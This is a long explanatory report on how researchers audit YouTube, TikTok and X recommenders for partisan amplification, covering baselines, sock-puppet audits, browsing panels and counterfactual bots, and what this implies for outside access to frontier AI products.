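# What audits of partisan content on recommender systems can teach about independent access to frontier AI products

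## What it means for a system to amplify or moderate partisan consumption

A recommender is software that selects and orders the items an online service shows its users, such as videos, posts or accounts to follow. Recommenders produce YouTube's homepage, the suggestions beside each video, and the main feeds of Facebook, X and TikTok. The EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *General Provisions*, defines them broadly, as any fully or partly automated system that a platform uses to suggest information or set its order or prominence, including in search results.

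Large recommenders usually work in two stages, as Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich describe in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* (2023). Scoring every post for every user would take too much computing, so a lightweight model or a set of rules first picks a smaller pool of candidates. A ranking model then scores each candidate for that user, and the platform sorts by score. The score mostly reflects predicted engagement, such as views, clicks and watch time. Other components also affect what users see, including models that suggest accounts to follow, models that rate posts for toxicity, and handwritten rules such as a limit on consecutive posts from one account. The user's clicks and follows then feed back into the system and affect later recommendations.

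That loop worried people. In a New York Times essay, *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, Tufekci (2018) described watching Donald Trump's rallies on YouTube to check some quotations. The site then began to autoplay white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. When Tufekci opened another account and watched Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, it soon played left-wing conspiracy videos. Videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. Tufekci's explanation was that Google earns more the longer people watch, and its software had apparently learned that people are drawn to more extreme content than they started with.

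In *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, Morris (2018) reported on Tufekci's essay for Fortune and rightly called the exercise unscientific, since one person used a couple of accounts and had nothing to compare them with. Still, a Wall Street Journal investigation, helped by a former YouTube engineer, came to similar conclusions. Tufekci also had an excuse for the thin evidence, since Google was "loath to share information with independent researchers".

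Outsiders who wanted better evidence turned to audits. In an audit, someone independent of a system's maker systematically tests how the system behaves or what it causes. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) traces the method to field experiments that social scientists have run for decades, typically to uncover discrimination. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) repeats a standard list of five designs for auditing algorithms. One is reading the code, the only one that needs the company's help. The others are studying willing users, scraping pages, running fake accounts ("sock puppets"), and crowdsourcing the work.

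### The effect is a difference

An auditor of partisan content needs a partisan score, a number that places a video, channel, source or answer on a left-right scale. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, gave every video the score of its channel. The scores have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.08, and positive scores are to the right. A video within 0.08 of zero counts as centrist, one between 0.08 and 0.16 as right, and one above 0.16 as far right, with matching bands on the left.

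The effect of a recommender is then a subtraction:

effect = average partisan score with the system − average partisan score under a baseline

The baseline is the alternative against which the system is up for comparison, such as a chronological feed or the user's own choices. A positive result is an amplifying effect, meaning more partisan consumption with the system than under that baseline, and a negative result is a moderating effect. (For a left-leaning user, flip the signs first, so that a larger number always means more partisan.)

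In an example with invented figures, a right-leaning viewer chooses to watch videos that average 0.20. A feed of recommendations alone would average 0.12, and a feed of the viewer's subscriptions alone would average 0.05.

| Baseline | Score under the baseline | Score with recommendations alone | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The viewer's own choices | 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.08 (moderating) |
| Subscriptions alone | 0.05 | 0.12 | +0.07 (amplifying) |

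Both rows describe the same recommender. A newspaper could accurately report that it moderates partisan consumption or that it amplifies it, depending on which row the newspaper used. The relevant row depends on the question. A parent who wonders whether YouTube leads a teenager further than the teenager would go anyway needs the own-choices baseline. A regulator considering whether to make platforms offer a subscriptions-only feed needs the other comparison, because that feed is what users would get instead.

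Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that YouTube's recommender had a moderating effect relative to a baseline of the viewer's own choices. (They calculate experience minus algorithm, so a positive number in their results means moderation.) *Making Amplification Measurable* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) defines "relative algorithmic amplification" as the change in what a platform distributes under one algorithm compared with another, with user behaviour held constant. The own-choices baseline instead holds the algorithm constant and changes the user's behaviour. It measures how much a person's choices add to what the recommender offers, but does not show what would happen if YouTube changed its software. A recorded viewing history also partly reflects the recommender, since some of the clicks in it will have been on recommendations.

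Stray, Thorburn and Bengani say there is no neutral baseline that settles the matter, and suggest comparing several algorithms at once. The usual baseline is the reverse chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. A well-known study of politicians' tweets divided the reach of a set of tweets among users with the algorithmic feed by their reach among users with the chronological one. This gives a ratio, rather than the difference used in the formula above, and a ratio above one means amplification. Tech Policy Press' *What Will Amplification Mean in Court* calls this method reasonable for Twitter but hard to apply elsewhere, partly because politicians' accounts are easy to list, while a category like "health misinformation" would require someone to classify every item on the platform.

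Lum and Lazovich found a deeper problem with the chronological baseline by simulating 100 accounts with identical tastes. In each round, every account posted a number drawn at random from the same distribution. The ranking showed users the posts closest to their own, but gave a favoured group of accounts an undeserved boost. Users followed each account they saw with a probability of 5 percent. After 50 rounds, Lum and Lazovich compared how often the favoured group appeared in the ranked feed and in a chronological feed. When the boost had been constant throughout, they measured no amplification, however large the boost was. If the past rounds had been fair, they would have found that a large boost gave the favoured accounts about four times as many impressions as the chronological feed did.

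This happened because users had spent 50 rounds following accounts the ranking promoted, so by then the chronological feed was full of those accounts too. When the past boost was large and the current one small, the ratio fell below one, and the favoured accounts looked disadvantaged. Lum and Lazovich acknowledge that the model is crude, since real people do not follow accounts at random. But something similar happens on a real platform. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that X's algorithmic feed led users to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them after switching to the chronological feed.

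The length of a comparison also matters. In some experiments, users have taken three to six months to adapt to a new algorithm, according to Stray, Thorburn and Bengani. Creators also change what they make in response. A two-week test may well have different effects from a permanent change in policy.

### Shown, consumed, believed, felt

Studies of recommenders measure at least four different outcomes: what the system shows people, what people consume, what they come to believe, and how hostile they feel toward the other political side. Headline writers tend to treat a finding about one as a finding about all four.

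The best-explored gap is between what a system recommends and what people consume. Audits in which a script blindly clicks recommendations had found that the clicks led to more extreme videos, but real people's browsing records suggested that recommendations were not the main route to such videos. To study this conflict, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, simulated 600 users and 600 items across five topics from far left to far right, with a recommender that suggests what similar users have consumed. When simulated users clicked at random after one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13 to 17 percent over 20 steps. When users clicked according to their tastes, they consumed no more extreme items than they would have by choosing from the whole catalogue without a recommender, and on average they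 consumed fewer.

The makers of this toy model offer it as an existence proof that both findings can be true at once. It does not establish that YouTube works this way, but it does show why a script that clicks everything is a poor guide to what people consume. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues think simple input-output audits suit systems that give one answer to one input, such as software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They think these audits suit radicalisation badly, because it would have to build up over many rounds between a person and a system.

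There is still a case for measuring what people see. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani prefer impressions, the number of times people saw an item, because users have little control over which posts appear in their feeds and a great deal over which ones they like or share. That seems right for judging a platform's design, but impressions alone aren't enough to judge whether anyone's media diet became more partisan.

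Click logs don't record people's beliefs or their hostility toward the other party, so researchers measure these with surveys. For hostility, they commonly use a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 to 100. The gap between a person's ratings of their own party and the other one is a measure of affective polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues measured opinions and hostility separately in an experiment with 4,965 X users. Moving people from the chronological to the algorithmic feed for about seven weeks shifted their opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index, but had no significant effect on affective polarisation. Someone who saw only the polarisation result could have wrongly concluded that X's algorithm has no political effect.

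*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern. The study had 9,386 participants, including a control group, and used a browser extension to rearrange feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. The rearranged feeds narrowed the thermometer gap by a small amount, about 1.5 degrees, but had no detectable effect on people's knowledge of the news or their empathy for the other side. An effect on one outcome is therefore weak evidence about another, and an auditor has to say in advance which outcome the audit is about.

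### AI products and the access they would need

Many people now ask chatbots political questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best available, and frontier developers as the companies that train or significantly extend such systems. The products at issue are those the companies offer to the public: chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, AI search that writes an answer from web pages, AI browsers that read and act on pages for the user, and assistants that remember earlier conversations.

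The same subtraction works in principle for AI products. An auditor can give a partisan score to an answer, or to the sources it cites, and compare it with the score under a baseline, perhaps the same question with memory switched off, an ordinary page of search results, or last year's model. The baseline is harder to choose in practice because a chatbot composes new text each time instead of reordering existing items as a feed does, and auditors can only guess what the user would otherwise have read. If an assistant uses memory to infer a user's politics and shifts its answers toward them, an auditor using a test account with no history will also miss the shift.

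How much of this an outsider can check depends on their access, and three kinds matter. Black-box access only lets a tester send inputs to a system and see its outputs. Anyone with an account has a version of it. It is enough for recording what a product shows a tester, but poor for explaining why. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that testers cannot study the model separately from the filters around it and can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs.

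White-box access is the ability to inspect a model's internal workings, such as its weights (the numbers learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes for a particular input). Casper and colleagues argue that it lets auditors find rare failures and dormant harmful capabilities that they would miss by only questioning the model. It might also reveal whether a model tracks a user's likely party, but it would not reveal how many users ask about politics.

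To tell whether a system amplifies or moderates partisan consumption, an auditor needs usage data, meaning records of what real users asked, saw and did, including conversation logs. Writers on audits classify this data differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) puts logs and prompts under "grey-box" access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the same term for a partial view of the model's internals, and Brundage and colleagues list logs as "outside-the-box", together with source code and training data. A company could therefore grant "grey-box access" to part of a model's internals and still give an auditor of political influence nothing useful.

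The companies hold almost all of the usage data, but researchers have found ways to collect some of it independently. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) describes how researchers at the Allen Institute for AI offered the public free chatbots running on OpenAI's models and collected the conversations in a dataset called WildChat, though these users were not typical of ChatGPT's. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers recruited 300 people who requested their own ChatGPT histories under EU data protection law and donated them. Even complete logs would not supply the baseline. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that logs capture natural use far better than laboratory studies do, but were not designed to separate cause from effect. If a log is full of partisan answers, the product may have a partisan lean, or its users may have asked leading questions.

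Brundage and colleagues report that developers currently decide who gets outside access, which is often no more than the ability to send queries. They propose graded levels of audit assurance, with deeper access at higher levels. Evaluators who get non-public information mostly study biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers and deception by the models. Their work largely omits political influence on ordinary users, which researchers on recommenders have studied for years, mostly without the platforms' help. The question is whether the recommender research can guide decisions about who gets access to AI products, what they can access, and on what terms.

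## Scripted accounts and browsing panels

Auditors who get no help from a platform have mostly either sent scripted users to it and recorded what it showed them, or studied real people who agreed to have their browsing logged. The two methods have led to different conclusions about YouTube, largely because their designs differ.

In a sock-puppet audit, the auditor creates accounts for a script or an AI agent to run and splits them into groups, such as left, right and untrained. The left and right accounts watch, search for or like partisan material until the recommender has some behaviour to base its recommendations on. The auditor then records what the recommender offers each account, gives every item a partisan score, and compares the groups. The method is attractive because the auditor controls everything the accounts do. If the recommendations differ more between groups than between identical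 accounts, the likely cause is the system's response to the accounts' behaviour.

### A hundred thousand scripted viewers

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues ran this kind of audit with 100,000 sock puppets in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023). Each puppet was an automated browser that watched 100 videos for 30 seconds each, all in one of five categories ranging from very left to very right. The browsers did not log in because, according to the audit's 2022 preprint, creating so many Google accounts was infeasible and YouTube can personalise through cookies anyway. After training, each puppet recorded its homepage, then opened one of the training videos and followed the "up next" recommendation 20 times, as autoplay would.

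To score a video, Haroon and colleagues looked up the people who had tweeted it and counted how many well-known left-wing accounts (L) and right-wing accounts (R) those people followed:

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

If the counts were 30 right-wing and 10 left-wing, the video would score 20/40, or 0.5, which is "right" because "very right" starts at 0.6. The method scores each video individually, whereas most earlier work gave every video its channel's score. But it measures a video's audience on Twitter rather than its content, and it can't score videos that hardly anyone tweeted.

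The top homepage recommendation was very left for 58.0 percent of the very-left puppets and very right for 65.5 percent of the very-right ones. Across the eight videos visible without scrolling, the figures fell to 33.6 and 48.0 percent. Puppets also saw some videos from the other side, though very-right puppets saw fewer of them. Centrist puppets got more right-leaning videos than centrist videos.

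So YouTube tailored its recommendations to the puppets' politics, but whether it amplified partisan content again depends on the baseline. A very-right puppet had watched only very-right videos, and YouTube then recommended a more mixed set. Those recommendations were moderating relative to the puppet's own history, but amplifying relative to a centrist puppet's homepage.

The published version describes the trend more cautiously than the preprint, which had called the recommendations "increasingly radical". Over the 20 steps, the average slant of the like-minded videos moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left puppets and from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right ones, shifts that Haroon and colleagues consider too small to matter much. Very-right puppets did get 37 percent more very-right videos by the end of the trail, but there was no comparable rise for very-left puppets.

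Haroon and colleagues also checked the recommendations against lists of 4,150 "problematic" channels. These channels' share rose from 1.2 percent at the first step to 2.5 percent at the tenth, and about 36 percent of puppets encountered at least one. But the lists are broad, with categories for socialists and religious conservatives as well as QAnon and white identitarians.

### TikTok, and YouTube's news page in France

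TikTok suits scripted accounts better than YouTube does, because its main feed plays the next video. A YouTube viewer usually picks from a list, so a script has to guess which video a person would pick.

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, created 21 accounts a week from April to November 2024. They used VPNs and false GPS signals to place the accounts in New York, Texas or Georgia. The partisan accounts spent a day watching up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos, then six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. A few untrained accounts in Georgia served as controls. Three language models labelled the videos by majority vote, using English transcripts, which existed for only 23 percent of the unique recommended videos. (A large sample of videos without transcripts had a similar partisan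 mix.)

Republican-trained accounts received about 11.8 percent more videos aligned with their own party than Democratic-trained accounts did, while Democratic-trained accounts received about 7.5 percent more from the opposing party. Most of the gap came from videos attacking the other party. The baseline for these comparisons is a feed that treats the two parties alike, but Republican videos may simply have been more popular. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore worked out what a recommender would have shown if it had picked videos by likes, comments, shares and similar measures, and found that these could not account for the skew. An engagement measure that outsiders can't see could still explain it, but only if the parties differed on that measure 98 times as much as they did on likes. How demanding that condition is depends on how much they differed on likes.

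*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, found a different lean. It ran 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. A language model read each video's description and transcript and decided whether it matched the account's assigned interest. If it did, the account watched the video in full, liked it and bookmarked it. Accounts with one-sided interests in US politics mostly got videos from their own side, and the mix did not drift over time. Four accounts that engaged with both sides got mostly left-leaning political videos, and the balance moved from about −0.7 to −0.8 on a scale where −1 means all left. Four accounts over nine days is little evidence, and Pecher and colleagues say that the news at the time may explain the result. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that TikTok's algorithm changed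 its lean, or to cite the 2024 result as a description of TikTok today.

How many videos accounts saw on their assigned subject depended more on the subject than on which side they took. Accounts interested in US politics saw 5,117 videos on it, while those interested in vaccines saw 126 on theirs and those interested in climate change saw 6. Cooking videos filled much of the vaccine and climate accounts' feeds. This was partly because the accounts were instructed to watch and like cooking videos too, but the political accounts had the same instructions and kept getting political videos. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel, 2025) found that YouTube's short-video feed moved away from politics even faster. The study started browsers with no history on videos about Taiwan's election or the South China Sea dispute. The next recommendation was usually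 off the topic, whether the browser had watched for three seconds or up to sixty.

Personalisation can also affect the comments under a video. Yan and Wu (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, compared the comments that 17 partisan accounts and five untrained ones saw under 65 politically neutral videos about the 2024 election. The accounts saw nearly the same set of comments, but the order differed a lot for about a quarter of the videos. In a pilot, passively watching partisan videos had not been enough to train accounts, so Yan and Wu made the accounts search for partisan channels first. They trained 20 partisan accounts and dropped three because TikTok's recommendations to them did not match the intended politics. An auditor who skips this check could mistake a failure of training for a neutral platform.

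Other auditors deliberately skip the training. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026) examines what YouTube recommends to viewers with no watch history. Between January and April 2022, during France's presidential campaign, the researchers ran more than 12,000 sessions in fresh browsers. Each browser opened a random video from the French news section and let autoplay choose four more. Politicians of the far left and far right were disproportionately visible among the political figures recommended, while newspapers and radio stations fared badly. This shows that political visibility can be skewed even when the viewer has no partisan watch history. It doesn't by itself show that the algorithm favours extremes, since politicians at the extremes may post more videos or attract more viewers. The data are also more than four years old.

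### What real people watched

A browsing panel is a group of people who let a research firm record the pages they visit. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by some of the researchers behind the counterfactual bots, used a panel run by the firm Nielsen. It analysed the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019, including more than 21 million video views. The researchers labelled 974 political channels and looked at which page each person had visited just before a video.

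For far-right videos, the previous page was another YouTube video 36 percent of the time, an outside website 41 percent, the YouTube homepage 8 percent and a search 6 percent. Hosseinmardi and colleagues read this as evidence that recommendations were not the main route. But the homepage also recommends videos, so recommendations could have played a part in about 44 percent of views. The share could be higher, because the method can misclassify a recommended video as an arrival from an outside website when someone has several tabs open. The comparison with other channels is more telling, since views of mainstream left-leaning videos came from the homepage or another video more often than views of far-right ones did.

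Far-right videos did not become more common as a viewing session went on, as they should have if recommendations were pulling people toward the far right. They were also no more common in long sessions than in short ones. People who mostly watched far-right channels on YouTube were about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to read far-right sites elsewhere.

The Nielsen data recorded the videos people watched but not the ones YouTube had offered them, which was a large gap. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) filled it with a browser extension that saved a copy of each YouTube video page, including the recommendations. The study followed 1,181 people from July to December 2020. The polling firm YouGov had surveyed all of them, and some were chosen for high racial or gender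 resentment or heavy YouTube use.

Only 6 percent of participants watched any video from an extremist channel, and 0.6 percent accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on such videos. About 85 percent of views of extremist channels came from people who subscribed to at least one of them, and about half of all views followed a visit to a page outside YouTube. Chen and colleagues counted a video visit as a "rabbit hole" only if a person followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to that channel or any other of its type. Such cases made up 0.01 percent of video visits and involved 3.0 percent of participants. The researchers treat these numbers as a lower bound and point out that small rates add up on a platform of YouTube's size.

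### Why the two designs disagreed

Haroon and colleagues used scripted accounts to test what YouTube recommends to someone who watches only very partisan videos. Browsing panels show that few people watch that way. The recommendations Chen and colleagues recorded are consistent with both findings. When someone was watching an extremist video, 41 percent of the recommendations beside it led to other extremist videos. When someone was watching mainstream news or something unrelated to politics, recommendations to extremist channels were very rare. So a recommender can show committed viewers plenty of extreme material while rarely recommending it to anyone else.

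Puppets also click on everything. More than a third of the puppets encountered a problematic channel, while 3 percent of Chen and colleagues' participants went down a rabbit hole. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the studies used different lists and counted different events, but the gap is about what one would expect if most people ignore most recommendations. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their audit shows what would happen if users followed the recommendations.

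The panels have the opposite weakness, since a loyal subscriber may have first found the channel through a recommendation years earlier. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) notes that both panel studies leave open whether recommendations matter for first exposure. Chen and colleagues raise the possibility that the people most open to extreme videos had already found them before YouTube changed its recommender in 2019. Separating people's preferences from the recommender's influence requires either an experiment or a design that combines bots with real users' histories.

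Scripts without any history can mislead in a different way. *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* (2023) compared recommendations from YouTube's programming interface, clean browsers and real users. Real users who searched for anti-vaccine videos got more pro-vaccine videos and fewer irrelevant ones than appeared with either automated method.

### Findings with a short shelf life

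Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to repeat earlier sock-puppet audits of how TikTok personalises its feed. The work took about nine person-months. One earlier team's code lacked essential parts, such as its database structure, and another's had disappeared from the web. TikTok kept changing its page layout while they worked. It banned five of their accounts during the audit and 15 more afterwards, and in Italy it banned accounts so quickly that they had to give up.

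When Mosnar and colleagues got the audit running in January and February 2025, they found that watch time shaped the feed most, whereas the earlier audits had found that following a creator did. They can't say how much of the difference comes from changes to TikTok and how much from changes to the method, because they had to rebuild the code, update the topics and fix what they considered mistakes in the original designs.

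How much an account's country appeared to affect its feed also depended on the measure. The effect was enormous under a strict measure of how many hashtags two feeds shared, and much smaller under a looser one. Even two accounts that behaved identically had an average hashtag overlap of only about 10 percent, so an auditor who compares one left-wing account with one right-wing account will find a difference whether or not politics affects their feeds.

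After the audit, the researchers used EU data protection law to request TikTok's records on their own accounts. The viewing history was almost complete, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. TikTok may never have used those likes and follows, in which case part of the experiment tested nothing. Real accounts that used only the website had the same gap, while actions in the phone app appeared normally. Auditors who look only at the screen cannot detect this gap.

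### AI agents as audit users

A script that watches everything with a certain hashtag imitates a person poorly. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) replaced the script with a language model in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They ran 1,120 agents on X for 24 days, starting on election day in November 2024. Each agent had one of 14 personas, which the researchers built from US census data and a Pew Research Center classification of political types. The agent read each post and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

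Every persona had 80 accounts. Some had the persona's standard profile, and others differed from it in the age, gender or location visible to X. Because the same persona made the decisions for all its accounts, Morosini and colleagues could test how X responds to a user's stated age, for example, separately from how people of that age behave. These details made almost no difference when averaged over all personas, but they did make a difference for particular personas, in different directions.

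The agents also looked at both of X's feeds. The algorithmic feed showed more posts that were toxic, polarising or right-leaning than the chronological feed did, but no significant increase in left-leaning posts. For right-leaning agents, it showed fewer left-leaning posts. This comparison has the same problem as others that use a chronological baseline, because the agents could follow authors they had found in the algorithmic feed, and those authors' posts could then appear in the chronological one.

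The agents' realism is harder to judge. Morosini and colleagues argue that oddities in the model's behaviour cancel out when they compare accounts with the same persona. That argument works for detecting whether X reacts to a stated age, but less well for estimating how much right-leaning material an actual conservative would see, because that depends on whether the agent clicks as a conservative would. Auditors of chatbots face the same problem when they simulate users.

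### The access behind these studies

None of these audits needed a platform to open its code or its internal logs. They combined several kinds of access that outsiders could get for themselves:

| Access | Who used it | What it supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Public pages, without logging in | Haroon and colleagues, Figeac and colleagues, Cakmak and colleagues | Recommendations to scripted browsers |
| Ordinary user accounts | Ibrahim and colleagues, Pecher and colleagues, Yan and Wu, Mosnar and colleagues, Morosini and colleagues | Personalised feeds and comments |
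| Interfaces for metadata | Haroon and colleagues (Twitter), Hosseinmardi and colleagues (YouTube), Yan and Wu (TikTok) | Material for scoring or labelling, such as tweets, channel names and comments |
| Commercial panels | Hosseinmardi and colleagues (Nielsen), Chen and colleagues (YouGov) | Real people's browsing, and in the YouGov study the recommendations they saw |
| Legal requests for an account's own data | Mosnar and colleagues | A check on what TikTok had recorded |

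Platforms can withdraw some of this access or make it useless. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to continue past the January 2025 inauguration, but TikTok increased its bot detection after November 11 and they had to stop. YouTube's official interface did not support collecting Shorts, so Cakmak and colleagues used a commercial scraping tool and wrote their own software to capture the recommendations.

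Platforms don't directly control browsing panels, but the panels miss much of what people do on their phones. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that about 40 percent of people in a separate mobile panel visited YouTube at least once a month, compared with 20 percent in the desktop panel. The mobile data recorded how long people spent in the app, but not what they watched.

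## Bots that replay real users on YouTube

Scripted accounts show what YouTube recommends to a kind of viewer who may not exist, while browsing panels show what real people watched but not what they would have watched otherwise. Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined the two methods in a study published in PNAS in February 2024. Their bots replayed the recorded viewing of real Americans, and then some of the bots switched to following YouTube's recommendations. They found that the recommender had a moderating effect relative to one particular baseline, so the finding's significance depends on the choice of baseline.

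### How the experiment worked

The viewing histories came from Nielsen's desktop panel, which recorded the web browsing of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022. Of these, 48,026 watched at least one YouTube video, and 4,583 watched at least 140. The researchers took 24,871 histories from those 4,583 users, each a run of 120 videos starting at a random point.

They then sorted the histories into eight types of news diet, from mostly far left to mostly far right. For the main experiment they took 32 centrist histories and 93 far-right ones. The far-right histories fell into low (35), medium (41) and high (17) groups, according to how many far-right videos they contained and in what mix. The researchers call these 125 histories "focal users", but some people must have supplied more than one, because all the far-right histories in the data came from only 90 people.

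Each focal user had four bots, which were scripts logged in to their own Google accounts. In the learning phase, all four watched the first 60 videos of the history in the same order, so that YouTube had the same information about each of them. In the observation phase, they watched 60 more videos and chose them in different ways:

| Bot | What it watched in the observation phase |
|---|---|
| Control | The next 60 videos in the real person's history |
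| Up next | The first video in the sidebar, every time |
| Random sidebar | A random pick from the top 30 videos in the sidebar |
| Random homepage | A random pick from the top 15 videos on the homepage |

The last three are the counterfactual bots. Two accounts with identical histories get somewhat different recommendations, so the researchers repeated the experiment two or three times for most focal users. This produced 1,304 runs of 120 videos each.

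The main measure is a subtraction:

preference = experienced partisanship − algorithmic partisanship

Experienced partisanship is the partisan score of what the control bot watched, and algorithmic partisanship is the score of what a counterfactual bot watched. For a right-leaning user, a positive difference between the first score and the second means the user watched more partisan videos than the recommendations alone would have supplied. The researchers treat that as a moderating effect of the recommender.

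The comparison is more credible because the researchers sorted the histories using only the first 60 videos. If they had used all 120, they would have picked people partly for watching far-right videos in the second half, and that selection alone would have made the control bots look partisan. As it was, some of the people they picked had probably been in an unusually partisan spell, and their later viewing would tend to drift back toward the centre, which works against the study's finding.

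### What the bots watched

On average, all three kinds of counterfactual bot watched less partisan videos than the control bots. The difference was small for centrist users, with a standardised effect size below 0.2 according to the preprint, and grew across the low, medium and high far-right groups.

The researchers also ran several checks that two reviewers had suggested. Bots that replayed mostly far-left histories produced a similar pattern, as did bots that replayed the 17 most far-right histories and also subscribed to each person's three most-visited channels. The researchers found similar results when they replaced the partisan score with a measure of how "anti-establishment" a channel presents itself as being. When they used a popularity score instead, they found no consistent effect in either direction.

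Hosseinmardi and colleagues also looked at bursts, in which someone watches several far-right videos in quick succession. The earlier Nielsen panel study had found that bursts of two to four such videos predict more partisan viewing later, but it could not establish whether the person or the recommender was responsible. If YouTube overreacted to bursts, the counterfactual bots should have caught up with the control bots after one. Instead, the gap was wider when more of the last six videos in the learning phase were far-right. They conclude that a burst signals a change in what the person wants. That is a reasonable reading of what happens after a burst, but the experiment can't show what started it, which may have been a recommendation.

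### Three coefficients that are easy to misread

The study's most quotable numbers are 0.029 for up next, 0.016 for the random sidebar and 0.047 for the random homepage. They come from a regression that predicts the gap between the control bot and a counterfactual bot at each step of the observation phase:

gap = α + β₁ × step + β₂ × centrist videos + β₃ × right videos + β₄ × far-right videos

The three video counts refer to the learning phase. The values of α are intercepts, but they could be mistaken for the average moderating effect because the published table labels their row "preference". Each one is the gap the regression predicts at step zero for someone who watched no centrist, right or far-right videos in that phase. None of the focal users fits that description, because the researchers chose them for their centrist or far-right viewing.

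The other terms matter a great deal for an actual viewer. Each far-right video in the learning phase adds 0.003 to the predicted gap for up next and the random sidebar, and 0.002 for the homepage. Each centrist video subtracts 0.001 for up next and the homepage but adds 0.001 for the random sidebar, an exception not mentioned in the article's prose. The last column below applies these coefficients to an invented viewer who watched 30 centrist and 30 far-right videos in the learning phase.

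| Rule | Intercept | Intercept as a share of the score's standard deviation (0.08) | Predicted gap for the invented viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up next | 0.029 | 36% | about 0.09 |
| Random sidebar | 0.016 | 20% | about 0.14 |
| Random homepage | 0.047 | 59% | about 0.08 |

Hosseinmardi and colleagues infer from the intercepts that homepage recommendations are the most moderate, followed by the up-next video and then the rest of the sidebar. For the invented viewer, the order is reversed. The published coefficients have only three decimal places, which could put each prediction off by about 0.03, and the regression explains only 3 to 7 percent of the variation in the gap, so the ranking is uncertain. The main result doesn't depend on it, because the article also plots the scores of all four bots directly, and those plots are better evidence than α.

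If recommendations led people down a rabbit hole, the bots that followed them should have watched increasingly partisan videos, relative to the control bots, over the course of the 60 videos. The coefficient for the step number is 0.000 under all three rules, and the researchers conclude that viewing paths become neither more nor less extreme over time. The preprint marked this coefficient as highly significant for up next, while the published version shows no significant effect. A coefficient that rounds to 0.000 could be almost 0.0005, which would add up to almost 0.03 over 60 videos, about as much as the up-next intercept. The regression therefore rules out a large change in either direction, but not a modest one.

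### How quickly YouTube forgets

The second experiment tested whether YouTube keeps recommending extreme videos to people who have lost interest in them. The researchers took 44 focal users from the medium and high far-right groups. Some bots watched 30 videos from a far-right history and others watched 120. All the bots then switched to the history of a randomly chosen centrist user, while the researchers recorded the sidebar and homepage recommendations at each step.

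The sidebar recommendations became indistinguishable from a centrist user's within about 30 videos of the switch, and the longer far-right history did not slow this. The homepage changed more slowly. Its average score also became moderate after about 30 videos, but it still showed a small share of far-right videos 90 videos after the switch, and the longer history slowed the change. Hosseinmardi's explanation, as quoted by Reissman and Gardiner in *The YouTube Algorithm Isn't Radicalizing People*, is that the homepage caters more to a person's preferences while the sidebar depends more on the current video.

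The result is encouraging for someone who has firmly changed their mind. But the bots watched the centrist videos whatever YouTube offered them, so the experiment can't show whether leftover recommendations would tempt a person back. Bots that kept watching far-right videos continued to get sidebar recommendations almost as partisan as those in the learning phase.

This also affects how to read the first experiment. When a counterfactual bot picks a moderate video, the video enters its watch history and YouTube adjusts the bot's recommendations. If the sidebar adapts within about 30 videos, many of the recommendations the bot saw in the second half of the observation phase may have been responses to its own earlier picks. A committed far-right viewer who keeps choosing far-right videos wouldn't get those recommendations.

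### Moderate compared with what?

According to the study's abstract, earlier work lacked the right comparison, "what a user would have viewed in the absence of algorithmic recommendations". The bots don't supply it either, because the control bot replays what a person watched on the real YouTube, while the site was recommending videos to them. Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023), in *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, say that nearly three-quarters of viewing comes through recommendations. The share is probably lower for far-right videos, going by the earlier panel study, but it is still substantial.

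The experiment compares following recommendations alone with ordinary use of YouTube, which mixes recommendations with searches, subscriptions and links from other sites. A co-author's summary of the study defines the effect as the difference between what a real user watched and what they would have watched if recommendations had determined their viewing.

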